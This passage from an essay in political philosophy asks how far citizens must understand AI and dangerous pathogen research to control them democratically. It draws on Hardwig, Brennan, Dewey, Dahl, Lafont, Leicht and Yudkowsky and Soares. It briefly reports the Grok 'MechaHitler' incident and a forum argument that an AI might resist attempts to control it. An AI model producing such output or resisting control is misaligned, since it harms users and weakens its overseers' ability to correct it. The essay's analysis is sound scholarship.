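Even a citizen with plenty of time would have to take most things on trust. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the best-known argument for this second premise. Suppose a virologist has good evidence that a mutation makes a virus more dangerous, and a voter has none. Hardwig argues that the voter can still rationally believe this if she has good reasons to think the virologist has good reasons, even if she could never follow the evidence herself. If she insisted on thinking for herself, she would replace a tested belief with a cruder one. She may raise objections, but only experts can judge whether they are any good.

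Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how a colleague had arrived at a given number. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

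Hardwig thought that a voter's reasons for trusting a virologist are not themselves evidence about the virus. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but accepts the rest of Hardwig's argument. Almassi seems to be right, since an honest expert's word does make a statement more likely to be true, but the disagreement matters little for governing technology.

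Hardwig's own exceptions matter more. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is protecting colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief or admit that she has no rational basis for choosing. Both situations are common in AI. Many leading researchers own shares in the companies whose products they assess, and in Field's survey safety researchers and academics differed widely on whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. A legislature can't really suspend judgment, because leaving a model unregulated is also a decision.

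Hardwig also limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence. At the start of his paper, he lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including "that nuclear power plants are not safe (enough)". An engineer can estimate how often a reactor will fail. Whether that is safe *enough* depends on how much risk people should accept in return for electricity, and her training gives her no special authority on that. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepted that public officials cannot avoid relying on experts, but warned that deference cuts off debate. This is probably most damaging when people mistake a question about acceptable risk for a technical one.

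### Harm to other people

The third premise concerns whom mistakes harm. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant, who could fairly object to losing his freedom that way. Brennan argues that voters also exercise power over other people, so citizens have a right to have competent people, acting in good faith, make the political decisions that could seriously harm them. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, which gives knowledgeable citizens more power, for instance through extra votes for those who pass a test. Epistocracy resembles, in milder form, what the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship, or rule by those judged to know best.

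Dangerous technologies seem to strengthen Brennan's case. Voters normally correct a bad decision by electing a new government, which can repeal a tax or reopen a hospital but cannot undo an epidemic. If the first decision has to be right, it seems reckless to leave it to people who misunderstand the technology, such as those who think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

But experts can make irreversible mistakes too. The Soviet government hid its biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, from its own public. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade. If, as Brennan argues, ignorant voters have no right to impose risks on others, neither do a company's engineers when they release a model they haven't properly tested.

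Experts may also be less cautious about AI than the public. *Artificial Debates* cites a Pew Research Center study in which 47% of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public. In the same study, 76% of the experts but only 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally. The experts may be more optimistic because they know more or because they have more to gain, and we can't tell which from these figures. Still, someone who worries most about irreversible mistakes might want the more anxious group to have a say.

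A version of Brennan's test about AI would be hard to write. Machine learning researchers would do very well on questions about their own subject, but many of those in Field's survey were unfamiliar with terms from AI safety. Examiners on AI policy would also have to mark contested answers, as the quiz writers did, and their marking would decide who got the extra votes.

### Trust without understanding

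*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that when people can't judge an AI system, explaining it to them better is the wrong response. The paper is the fullest defence of the fourth premise for AI.

Bran Knowles, of Lancaster University, and John Richards, of IBM, start from the fact that people often have no choice about AI. A woman who applies for a loan may not know that a program scored her application. Even if she knew, she couldn't assess the program, and she could avoid it only by giving up the loan. Researchers studying trust in AI had mostly imagined someone who examines a particular system, decides whether to accept the risk and acts on that decision. The applicant can do none of this, and she encounters more such systems every year.

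Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust AI as a whole, as people do with an institution such as medicine. By the institution they mean the rules that bind AI companies and the resources for enforcing them, rather than the companies themselves. A patient trusts a stranger in a white coat because she assumes that somebody checked the doctor's training and would punish malpractice. For AI, Knowles and Richards want developers to document how they built and tested each system, and outside auditors with legal powers to decide from the documents whether it is acceptable. The decisions would gradually form something like case law, which would help auditors treat similar systems alike.

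People would also have to see this working. Regulators and companies should announce when they find and withdraw a harmful system, and should explain how the rules address the public's worries. They should not explain how the systems work, because Knowles and Richards think this would reduce trust by suggesting that people must judge each system for themselves. They offer no experiment to support this prediction, and it fits loan applicants better than the many people who now choose a chatbot and have to decide every day how far to rely on it.

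The paper offers experts only limited support. Knowles and Richards think the public has good reason to distrust AI until effective regulation exists, so a company can't use their argument to ask for trust in advance. People don't need technical understanding, but they do need enough policy understanding to know that someone competent has the resources to examine AI and the authority to act on the findings. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation.

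The model's main weakness is that a regulator can look effective without being effective. It could make a show of withdrawing a few bad chatbots and miss a language model that helps people make pathogens. Knowles and Richards expect organisations that try to earn trust to become more trustworthy, but some might only improve their publicity. Whether the public can tell the difference depends on how easily it can see failures.

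### What makes delegation work

Democracies have delegated technical decisions to independent agencies for decades, sometimes with great success. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the company had not shown that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey's decision protected most American families without requiring them to understand pharmacology.

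Central banks work differently, because inflation isn't something they can approve or reject. The government chooses the inflation target, and since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Voters don't need to know how interest rates affect prices to see that prices have risen too fast.

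In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and another agency investigates crashes, so the FAA isn't the only judge of its own work. But the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the rest. The public could see that something had gone wrong, and investigators could find out what. If a technology's first serious failure might kill millions, far more people could die before anyone corrected the regulator.

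The table compares the conditions that seem to have helped these agencies with the position in AI and biological research.

| What helps | Older agencies | AI models | Research on dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed aim | Low inflation, drugs that do more good than harm, no crashes | People disagree about how to weigh growth, jobs, child safety and the risk of catastrophe | Everyone wants to prevent outbreaks, but scientists disagree about which research is worth the risk |
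| Failures that outsiders can see | Prices and crashes are hard to hide | Users notice everyday harms, but may not see the worst ones coming | Accidents are rare, and outsiders may never hear of them |
| Reliable tests | Drug trials and aircraft testing have long-established methods | Testers can miss an ability, and new models need new tests | Containment has clear standards, but nobody can always predict what an experiment will create |
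| Distance from the people regulated | Usually strong in central banks, weaker at the FAA | Companies employ many of the people who could do the testing | Reviewers are often colleagues in the same field or institution |
| Power to stop things | The FDA can refuse a drug, and the FAA can ground an aircraft | Powers vary by country, and nobody can recall a downloaded model | In the United States, much of the oversight depends on government funding |

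Neither field meets these conditions well, though governments can improve some of them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute recruited technical staff from leading AI companies. Such hiring should produce better tests, but it doesn't create much distance from the industry. Delegation probably works best on narrow questions, such as whether a model gives useful help with a particular pathogen, because a legislature can say what it wants to prevent and a second team can repeat the test.

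Even a good agency can lose its authority when people dispute its aim. In the 1980s people with AIDS were dying while the FDA waited for drug trials to finish. Members of the protest group ACT UP argued that dying patients should be free to take greater risks. They also learned enough about clinical trials to dispute the trials' design with the scientists in charge, and officials and researchers changed some of their rules as a result. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) uses the group as evidence that lay people can successfully challenge credentialed experts on highly technical subjects, though this probably takes a lot of organisation and hard work and succeeds only on narrow questions. The activists needed technical understanding to criticise the trials, but not to say how much risk a dying person should be allowed to take, and on that question they arguably had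 more authority than the statisticians.

### Whether to build a mass movement

Experts who don't wait for public understanding might still welcome public support. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, advises them not to organise that support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argued that a movement holds together around simple, fixed demands, while useful AI policy has to change with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its central demand would already have been unworkable.

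They would also have trouble measuring progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their supporters why. Nobody can measure reductions in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expected a movement to drift towards the worries that attract most of its supporters, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Politicians would then satisfy it with rules that sounded tough but did little for safety.

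Leicht also thought that organisers would damage the support that already existed. He argued that public opposition had helped to defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. If funders of AI safety groups were known to have organised such opposition, politicians could dismiss it. Experts would suffer too, because people would associate them with the wildest protesters. Leicht preferred narrowly focused groups with their own causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against child sexual abuse material.

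His opponents answer that politicians will not wait for experts either. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. AI safety advocates who stay away would leave that influence to companies and other causes. The insiders' victories have also been fragile. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included a transparency regime that they favoured, but the Trump administration rescinded the order. The movement has achieved little so far, however. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

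On capture, Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition would keep the group's demand fixed, which Leicht also fears. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expected people with a poor grasp of the subject to overwhelm any broad alliance, and cited arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought that technical and policy specialists underestimate how much of a complex subject the public can understand.

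Leicht's main historical example is doubtful. He says the Brexit campaign was a coalition that did very well with a single demand but couldn't transfer its supporters to another issue. Yet Nigel Farage, one of its leaders, later drew many of the same voters to a new party, Reform UK, which campaigned mainly on immigration and won 14% of the vote in 2024. A movement can apparently change its demands if its supporters trust the leader or feel that the old grievance continues, though the new demands won't necessarily be wiser.

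*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries in which political messages about AI's economic effects changed which policies people preferred, but made them less willing to take political action. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes publicity will lead to mass protest. But the messages also reduced support for the more extreme petitions, which is some evidence against the worry that publicity pushes AI politics towards extremes. The experiments concerned jobs and the economy, so people might respond differently to warnings about catastrophe.

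In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht restated his case by distinguishing measures that need public pressure from those that need precision. He argued that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, cannot pass without public pressure, while others, including safety rules for the most advanced models and international treaties, can do more harm than good if legislators get the details wrong. He wanted experts and companies to settle the second group quietly while they could, and suggested that both sides use their political spending to keep these measures out of public debate for a time. That time may already be short, since later in 2026 ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* described AI as much more salient than six months earlier, with protests against data centres spreading across the United States.

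Leicht admits that the democratic objection to his advice "keeps me up". He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge them on their record. This fairly describes how representative government handles most technical laws, which a later legislature can repeal. His answer works less well for the policies he most wants to protect from publicity, because later elections may be unable to correct a serious mistake on advanced AI. Voters will also find it hard to judge a record if the people who made it have paid to keep the subject out of politics.

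## The case that democratic control needs an informed public

Many democratic theorists think people can't control a government, or the companies it regulates, unless they understand some of what it is doing. These theorists reject the idea that voters can simply wait and judge the results. Their arguments concern consent, accountability and information, and call for different kinds of understanding.

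The argument from consent is that people can't authorise what they don't understand. If a government funds research that could start a pandemic, its citizens have consented only if they know roughly what it is funding, what could go wrong and what else the government could have done. This is policy understanding, and most citizens would need it because, on this view, one adult can't consent for another.

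The accountability argument is that officials and companies can mislead people who can't check their claims. For example, The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues that secrecy around French nuclear tests in Polynesia helped expose thousands of civilians to radioactive poisoning. The islanders could have protected themselves without learning nuclear physics if they'd had honest measurements of the fallout and someone independent to interpret them. Accountability therefore requires a few outsiders, such as academics and specialist journalists, to understand the technology. Everyone else needs to understand policy well enough to follow their warnings and know whom to vote out or sue.

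According to the argument from information, citizens know things about harms and local conditions that experts miss. They gain this knowledge from their work or daily lives, without having to study first. They need to know where to report it, and officials have to listen.

### Dewey's reply to technocracy

John Dewey thought Lippmann had written perhaps the most effective indictment of democracy ever, and he accepted much of it. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined the public as everyone indirectly affected by other people's dealings, when the effects are serious enough that someone should manage them. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails and empties a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner is part of the public affected by the deal between the fraudster and the AI company, even though she had no part in it. People in a small town could usually see who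 was affecting them, but Dewey thought that people in an industrial society felt the effects without being able to trace the causes, and so couldn't organise.

Dewey didn't think rule by experts would solve this. If the masses were as ignorant and fickle as their critics believed, they would be unlikely to let intellectuals govern them. The experts would need a powerful ally, either big business, which would make them its tools, or the masses, with whom they would have to share power. Dewey also thought that experts are best at carrying out policies, so somebody must already have chosen good ones. And experts who formed a ruling class would lose touch with the needs they were meant to serve. Dewey wrote that the man who wears a shoe "knows best that it pinches", even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

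Dewey wanted experts to investigate and publish the facts, and citizens to decide what to do about them. Citizens would need to be able to judge how the research bears on their common concerns, but not to carry it out. He thought critics underestimated this ability because they had only seen people whom secrecy and propaganda had deprived of facts. A mechanic in the 1920s could talk about ohms and amperes, which Isaac Newton could not, because the mechanic's society had supplied the ideas.

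Later evidence suggests that supplying facts isn't enough. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996) that Americans knew roughly as much about politics around 1990 as in the 1940s, despite having much more schooling and far more news available. This doesn't refute Dewey, who wanted better public debate as well as more facts.

Dewey's shoe analogy also fits the worst risks poorly. Parents may notice that a chatbot is harming their son before any expert does, but nobody experiences the harm of a biological weapon until someone uses it. Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them as the consequences appeared. That is good advice for chatbots in schools, but it is much less useful when the first visible consequence of a mistake could be a pandemic.

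### Dahl on nuclear guardians

Robert Dahl took up nuclear weapons as the hardest case for democracy. He wrote in 1953 that democratic processes did "not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He returned to the problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and summarised its argument in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile during General Pinochet's rule.

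Dahl accepts that nuclear policy is extremely complicated, that its consequences could be enormous, and that no one can reasonably expect most people to acquire the specialised knowledge it needs. He also accepts that the idea of guardianship has attracted serious thinkers since Plato and Confucius. Brutal regimes have used it as an excuse, but he thinks this doesn't refute it, since democratic ideals would fail the same test. However, he argues that to justify their power, guardians would need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and the virtue to use both for the common good.

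Dahl begins with moral judgement. Someone has to decide whether it is right to threaten nuclear war to prevent it, which targets are permissible, whether to retaliate after an attack if that could achieve only revenge, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. American Catholic bishops had raised several of these questions in a 1983 pastoral letter. Dahl sees no reason to think weapons strategists answer them better than other people, and suspects their training may dull their moral sense.

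Their technical knowledge is also narrower than it looks. Dahl proposes testing anyone who claims a general science of government by having him state his policies in a dozen fields and asking specialists in each field to mark them. Even within their own field, nuclear planners made mistakes that common sense might have prevented. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and the Pentagon later proposed a return to single warheads. In 1982 the centre that would warn of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. An officer who had looked after the "football", the case holding the president's nuclear orders, wrote that no president he served could open it.

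Dahl's most original argument concerns risk. He borrows an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which asks people to choose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200. The other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Most people choose the certain 200. But when the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number who will die, most prefer the gamble, and sophisticated respondents change their minds as often as naive ones.

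Dahl then imagines two nuclear strategies. The first makes war less likely than the second does, but a war would kill almost every American instead of about a quarter of them. If the chances of war are *p* and *q*, the expected shares of the population killed are about *p* and *q*/4, so the second strategy kills fewer people on average whenever *q* is less than 4*p*. For example, if *p* is 10% and *q* is 30% (Dahl gives no figures for either), the expected losses are 10% and 7.5% of the population. Even a strategist who knew these numbers for certain couldn't tell from them whether to minimise average deaths, the chance of any nuclear war or the chance of losing the whole country.

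Dahl has shown that estimates of *p* and *q* don't settle the choice, but he goes too far when he concludes that the experts' advantage disappears in such cases. Somebody still has to make the estimates, and a person who knows how warning systems fail should do it better than one who doesn't.

Dahl's remaining objections are to guardians who can't be removed. Power tends to corrupt them, subordinates tell them what they want to hear, and nobody has found a reliable way to select good ones or dismiss bad ones. He also argues that people learn from their own political mistakes, but this argument is weak for nuclear weapons because there may be no chance to try again.

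These objections seem not to apply to most people who want to leave technical judgement to experts, since they want the experts to answer to an elected government. Dahl himself distinguishes guardianship from delegation. But in a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes in *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy*, he asks what happens if most people know too little to understand the terms on which they can safely delegate. In that case, he argues, they have given control away, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". A country could hold free elections and still lack democratic control of its nuclear weapons.

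### What Dahl proposed

Dahl wanted citizens to become "adequately enlightened", by which he meant that they should be able to answer certain questions. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), which restates his proposals, these are:

- Which of my problems need government action?
- What are the alternatives, and how likely are their various results?
- How much do I value each alternative, given those results?
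- To whom, and on what terms, can I safely leave the decisions I can't make well myself?

All of this is policy understanding. To help people gain it, Dahl imagined an interactive television service. A citizen could look up the issues that a random sample of 1,600 people thought most important, those that mattered to people like her, or those that scholars had listed. She could then read or watch an explanation at a level that suited her. Professional associations, rather than the government, would appoint the scholars who oversaw the material. Dahl also proposed panels of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, an early version of the mini-public. Officials who rejected a panel's advice would have to explain why.

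Dahl admitted he worried that the scholars might become guardians under another name. A more basic problem is that the service would help only people who used it. The internet now offers much of what he described, without the guarantee of accuracy, and most people don't use it to study weapons policy. Even during the smallpox scare of 2002, few American households looked for information about the disease.

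In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a more recent work, van Buuren doubts that any amount of public education would be enough for democratic control of nuclear weapons. She examines several views of what nuclear strategy requires and concludes that none of them makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. She attributes part of the conflict to features of the weapons themselves. A president who has minutes to respond to a missile warning can't consult anyone, however well voters understand deterrence, so voters could only discuss the policy in advance.

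### Blind deference

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has no objection to delegation, provided that people don't do it blindly. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont criticises proposals to improve democracy by handing decisions to experts or to small groups of citizens. Her critics disagreed about what counted as blind, so she distinguished three meanings in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020):

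| Kind of blindness | What the person lacks |
|---|---|
| Informational | Any knowledge of the issue |
| Reflective | Any reason for choosing this decision-maker |
| Political | Any reason to expect the decisions to match those she would make herself if she were informed and had thought about it |

According to Lafont, people can govern themselves if they are only informationally blind, but not if they are reflectively or politically blind. A woman who knows no virology can delegate a decision on pathogen research to someone who shares her view of how much risk is worth taking. But suppose she thinks about whom to choose and defers to a panel just because its members are likely to be correct. Lafont would still call this politically blind, because the woman doesn't know whether the panel's decision will go against everything she cares about.

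Lafont objects to deferring even to people who are probably right, because a person can't make a decision her own without knowing the reasons for it. "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own," she writes. Suppose a majority votes to allow gene editing of human embryos, and a citizen accepts this because she thinks majorities are usually right. She still doesn't know whether editing is acceptable because it is harmless or because the benefits outweigh the harm, so she can't tell which of her other beliefs she should change.

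This argument is convincing when a decision depends on values, but less so for factual questions. A citizen gives up no self-government by accepting a competent tester's answer about whether a language model can help a novice grow anthrax, because the answer doesn't depend on what she cares about. But her values do matter to whether the company should be allowed to release the model even if it can, and a panel of experts may not share them.

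Lafont adds that lawmakers owe a minority an answer to its worries, even ones they think foolish, because they are going to force that minority to obey. The answer must address what the minority actually believes. Scientists, by contrast, may ignore a theory that others disproved long ago. A government that approves a high-security laboratory would therefore have to answer the neighbours' fears even if it thought them exaggerated.

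Thomas Christiano, in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, points out that people in a society with a division of labour are often ignorant of politics and seem to decide on slim grounds. Lafont can accept this, because she asks only for some reason to expect agreement, and says that relying on a mistaken shortcut is different from deferring blindly. But this makes her standard easy to meet. A voter may trust a senator on AI because they belong to the same party, without knowing that AI companies paid for his campaign. This voter is not deferring blindly in Lafont's sense, but she has very little control over what the senator does.

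### What the sheep farmers knew

Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers is the standard evidence that lay people have knowledge experts lack. The government expected the restrictions on sheep to last three weeks, but the last of them ended after 26 years, and they eventually covered almost 10,000 British farms and more than four million sheep, as Nisbet records in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*.

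Measurements did much to expose the error about the soil. In April 1987, according to Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament, the government reported that tests on cut grass had shown upland soils binding caesium less well than lowland ones. The story therefore seems too neat when people tell it, as they sometimes do, as if the farmers had beaten the physicists at physics. Waldman, for example, writes in *The Physicist and the Shepherd* that the physicists predicted three weeks while the farmers, with no training in the subject, predicted years. The farmers corrected the scientists on how sheep behave behind fences, what they will eat and when a hill farmer has to sell his lambs. A workable policy needed this knowledge as well as the chemistry. Nisbet describes how the first response ignored the farmers' expertise, and how farmers, local officials and independent scientists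 came to work together over many years.

The farmers also held scientists to account, and they didn't need chemistry for that either. They noticed which scientists would admit ignorance. In *The science of the lambs*, Collins and Pinch (2014) quote a local representative of the farmers' union as saying, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

In the 1970s, when companies wanted to build a gas pipeline down the Mackenzie Valley, the Canadian government consulted residents before deciding. The judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into the pipeline's likely effects. He questioned engineers and biologists at formal hearings and travelled to 35 northern communities, where almost a thousand people spoke, many in Indigenous languages. Residents described where they hunted and what earlier projects had done to their towns. In 1977 Berger advised against any pipeline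 across the northern Yukon and recommended a ten-year delay in the valley. The residents didn't have to understand pipeline engineering, because engineers testified about it.

Experts who meet alone may also leave out questions that other people would have asked. In 1975 biologists gathered at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for moving genes between organisms, with hardly any public involvement. The organisers chose to leave out some subjects, including biological warfare. Researchers writing in The Conversation think that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have prevented today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease from being so expensive. The claim about price is hard to believe, since half a century of patents, drug pricing and insurance separates the meeting from the treatments.

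With AI, a nurse could fill the same role as the farmers if she noticed that her hospital's chatbot gave bad advice to patients with poor English, a case its developers had never tested. With dangerous pathogens, a laboratory technician might fill that role if she knows which safety rules her colleagues skip.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on knowing a little

Dewey, Dahl and Lafont ask for little or no technical understanding from ordinary citizens. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think some such understanding is useful. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries should agree by treaty not to build it. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an essay on the book's website, they ask which facts about language models matter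 for policy.

| Fact | Why they think it matters |
|---|---|
| Training a model is a separate phase from running it | A treaty can have different rules for each, but governments must be ready to rewrite it if a new algorithm merges them |
| Developers grow models and have limited ability to predict or control their behaviour | A model can misbehave although nobody told it to |
| A handful of people at Google invented the transformer, which is fairly simple and was a large improvement | Another small team could make a similar breakthrough |
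| The largest models have about 1% as many parameters as a human brain has synapses | AI is unlikely to stay at its present level |
| With the standard algorithm, ten times as much text can need a hundred times as much computing | Companies can't handle much larger projects just by buying more chips in proportion |

The distinction between training and running a model is probably the most useful of these for a legislator, because a law has to define what it regulates. The two overlap, though, because developers who train a model on tasks that a computer marks have to run it to produce the answers. A finished model can also often solve harder problems if it runs for longer, so a treaty that limited only training would miss some of the ways to make AI more capable. The comparison with synapses is weaker, since nobody knows whether a parameter functions like a synapse.

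The essay shows why it matters that developers grow models with an incident from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". It argues that the public should worry about xAI's motives if the company did this on purpose, and about companies' inability to predict what their products will do if it happened by accident. The incident seems to have been a mixture of the two, which the essay allows for. xAI blamed instructions that, among other things, had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and said it had not intended the result. A citizen who thinks that programmers write a chatbot's answers, as a fifth of Americans did in the Searchlight survey, would probably assume that somebody at xAI had written Grok's "MechaHitler" replies.

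Yudkowsky and Soares don't think most people in AI policy need to know how the inside of a transformer works. For each token, the network uses matrices to calculate a "query", a "key" and a "value", which determine how much each earlier token influences the result. At an AI policy conference in Washington, two people asked Yudkowsky how transformers work. He began explaining, and they eventually interrupted to say that they were AI programmers. They had been asking the same question of people who claimed to work in AI policy, and he was the first who could answer.

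He was "a bit worried to hear this". But the essay answers "Probably not" to the question of whether policy staff need to be able to sketch the matrices. The two would feel better if at least one person among dozens could, in case an important fact depended on a detail. That is a sensible standard for a government office, but it isn't a reason to teach voters about matrices. The anecdote is weak evidence about Washington, since we don't know how many people the programmers asked. Some of those people may also have known a lot about export controls or liability law, which may have been more useful in their jobs.

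The essay mainly argues that people who learn a little about modern AI see how little anyone understands it. One of its examples is SwiGLU, a component that improved transformers. The paper that introduced it offered no explanation of why it worked and jokingly attributed its success to "divine benevolence". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an industry representative may one day insist that the company understands what it is building. Someone who knows how developers grow AI can ask what makes the representative so sure. If the representative replies that only insiders could understand, that is reason for suspicion, because scientists with decisive evidence can usually point to an experiment or a formula.

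This is a practical version of the argument from accountability, and it requires a few hours' reading at most. But the listener still has to judge the reply, and if the representative cites an experiment, she will probably need another expert to tell her whether it supports his claim. The test is also less reliable for biological weapons, because an official may have a good reason not to describe his evidence.

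Partial knowledge can also mislead people. A forum post, *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, argues that the public feels safe partly because it assumes that someone programmed AI and understands it. Its author expects that correcting this belief would worry people more and help campaigns for regulation. Some commenters objected that nobody fully understands the weather, the immune system or many medicines either, yet people fly and take pills. Others replied that a medicine harms only those who take it and won't resist attempts to control it. Both sides accepted that developers can't trace most of what happens inside a model, but they disagreed about how dangerous that is, which the fact alone doesn't settle. Campaigners who publicise the fact because it frightens people, without mentioning how well developers can test and steer their models, are choosing what the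 public hears much as a company's marketing department does.

### Public buy-in for superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which proposed public agreement as a formal condition for developing a technology. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at almost every mental task. The ban would stay until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

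The two conditions divide the work roughly as Dahl would have wanted. Scientists judge whether people could control such a system, and the public decides whether it wants one. The statement doesn't define buy-in, however, or mention how much people would have to understand. A government could test for it in several ways:

| Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A large majority in opinion polls | The answers depend on the wording, and companies could pay for the advertising that produced them |
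| A referendum | Voters might know little about the risks, and one country would be deciding for the rest |
| A vote in the legislature | Most voters might not know what their representatives had approved |
| Approval by a random sample of citizens after long study | Everyone else would still not have agreed |

Public opinion would not have met the second condition when the statement appeared. In the institute's survey that autumn, 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or wanted none at all. But opinion could change quickly if a popular product made people more enthusiastic, and the condition would add little protection if enthusiasm were enough to meet it. It would add more if the majority had to last for several years, and if most of those in favour could describe what might go wrong and who could stop it, which they could do without knowing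 about transformers.

The statement requires public buy-in to lift the ban but not to impose it. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate but not to refrain from operating. This rule is harder to defend when waiting also does harm, for example by delaying a cure that superintelligence would have found. Superintelligence would also affect people in every country, including those whose governments never ask them. A strict test of consent would require their agreement too, and no existing institution could obtain it.

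### How much understanding to demand

The case for an informed public faces a dilemma. If democratic control requires most citizens to understand the technology, it is unattainable, because people score badly even on simple quizzes about technologies they use every day and have little personal incentive to learn more. If it requires them to understand only the policy questions, critics can reply that the case amounts to the weaker view that citizens should set aims and choose whom to trust.

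Dewey, Dahl and Lafont don't require everyone to understand the technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask for only a little technical understanding. So the important question is whether understanding policy differs from setting aims and trusting the right people.

Dahl's view and the weaker view disagree in at least one case. In 1984 most Americans wrongly believed that their country would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Suppose they had elected leaders who shared their aims and had sound reasons for planning to use the weapons first. On the weaker view, the system had worked. Dahl would disagree, because people who don't know what their officials are prepared to do can't set the terms for it. Lafont's account of deference is closer to the weaker view here, since a voter who trusted a president with similar values was wrong about the policy but wasn't deferring blindly.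 Her demand that officials justify their policies is stronger, because they can't justify a policy to people who think it is the opposite of what it is.

The same example suggests that even policy understanding may be too much to ask. If consent depends on it, people have consented to very few of the laws they live under and to little of the tax code. The best reply is probably to demand more understanding when a mistake would be harder to reverse, as doctors explain more before heart surgery than before putting a plaster on a cut. Citizens could then ignore most technical policy but would need to understand a few decisions, such as whether to allow superintelligence or experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily. They would have to know the options, the main risks, who decides, and the few technical facts that change the choice.

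That is more than they would learn from a party label and much less than they would learn from a course in machine learning or virology. It may still be more than most people will learn. If so, the argument from consent fails as a practical standard, but the arguments from accountability and information would still hold, because they require only a minority who can check the experts or report what the experts have missed.

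## The case that citizens need only set aims and choose whom to trust

If most people won't learn the options and risks even for a few important decisions, democratic control has to depend on something easier. Some theorists think citizens can control a government while knowing little about its policies, as long as they choose its aims and can tell whom to trust to pursue them.

### Citizens choose the aims

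Thomas Christiano develops this view in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). He thinks citizens can discuss and choose what their society should aim at, but can't work out the best means, because that takes expertise in economics, sociology and political science. He would leave that to legislators and their advisers. According to a critical account on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Christiano admits that voters know too little even to choose between a free-trade candidate and a protectionist.

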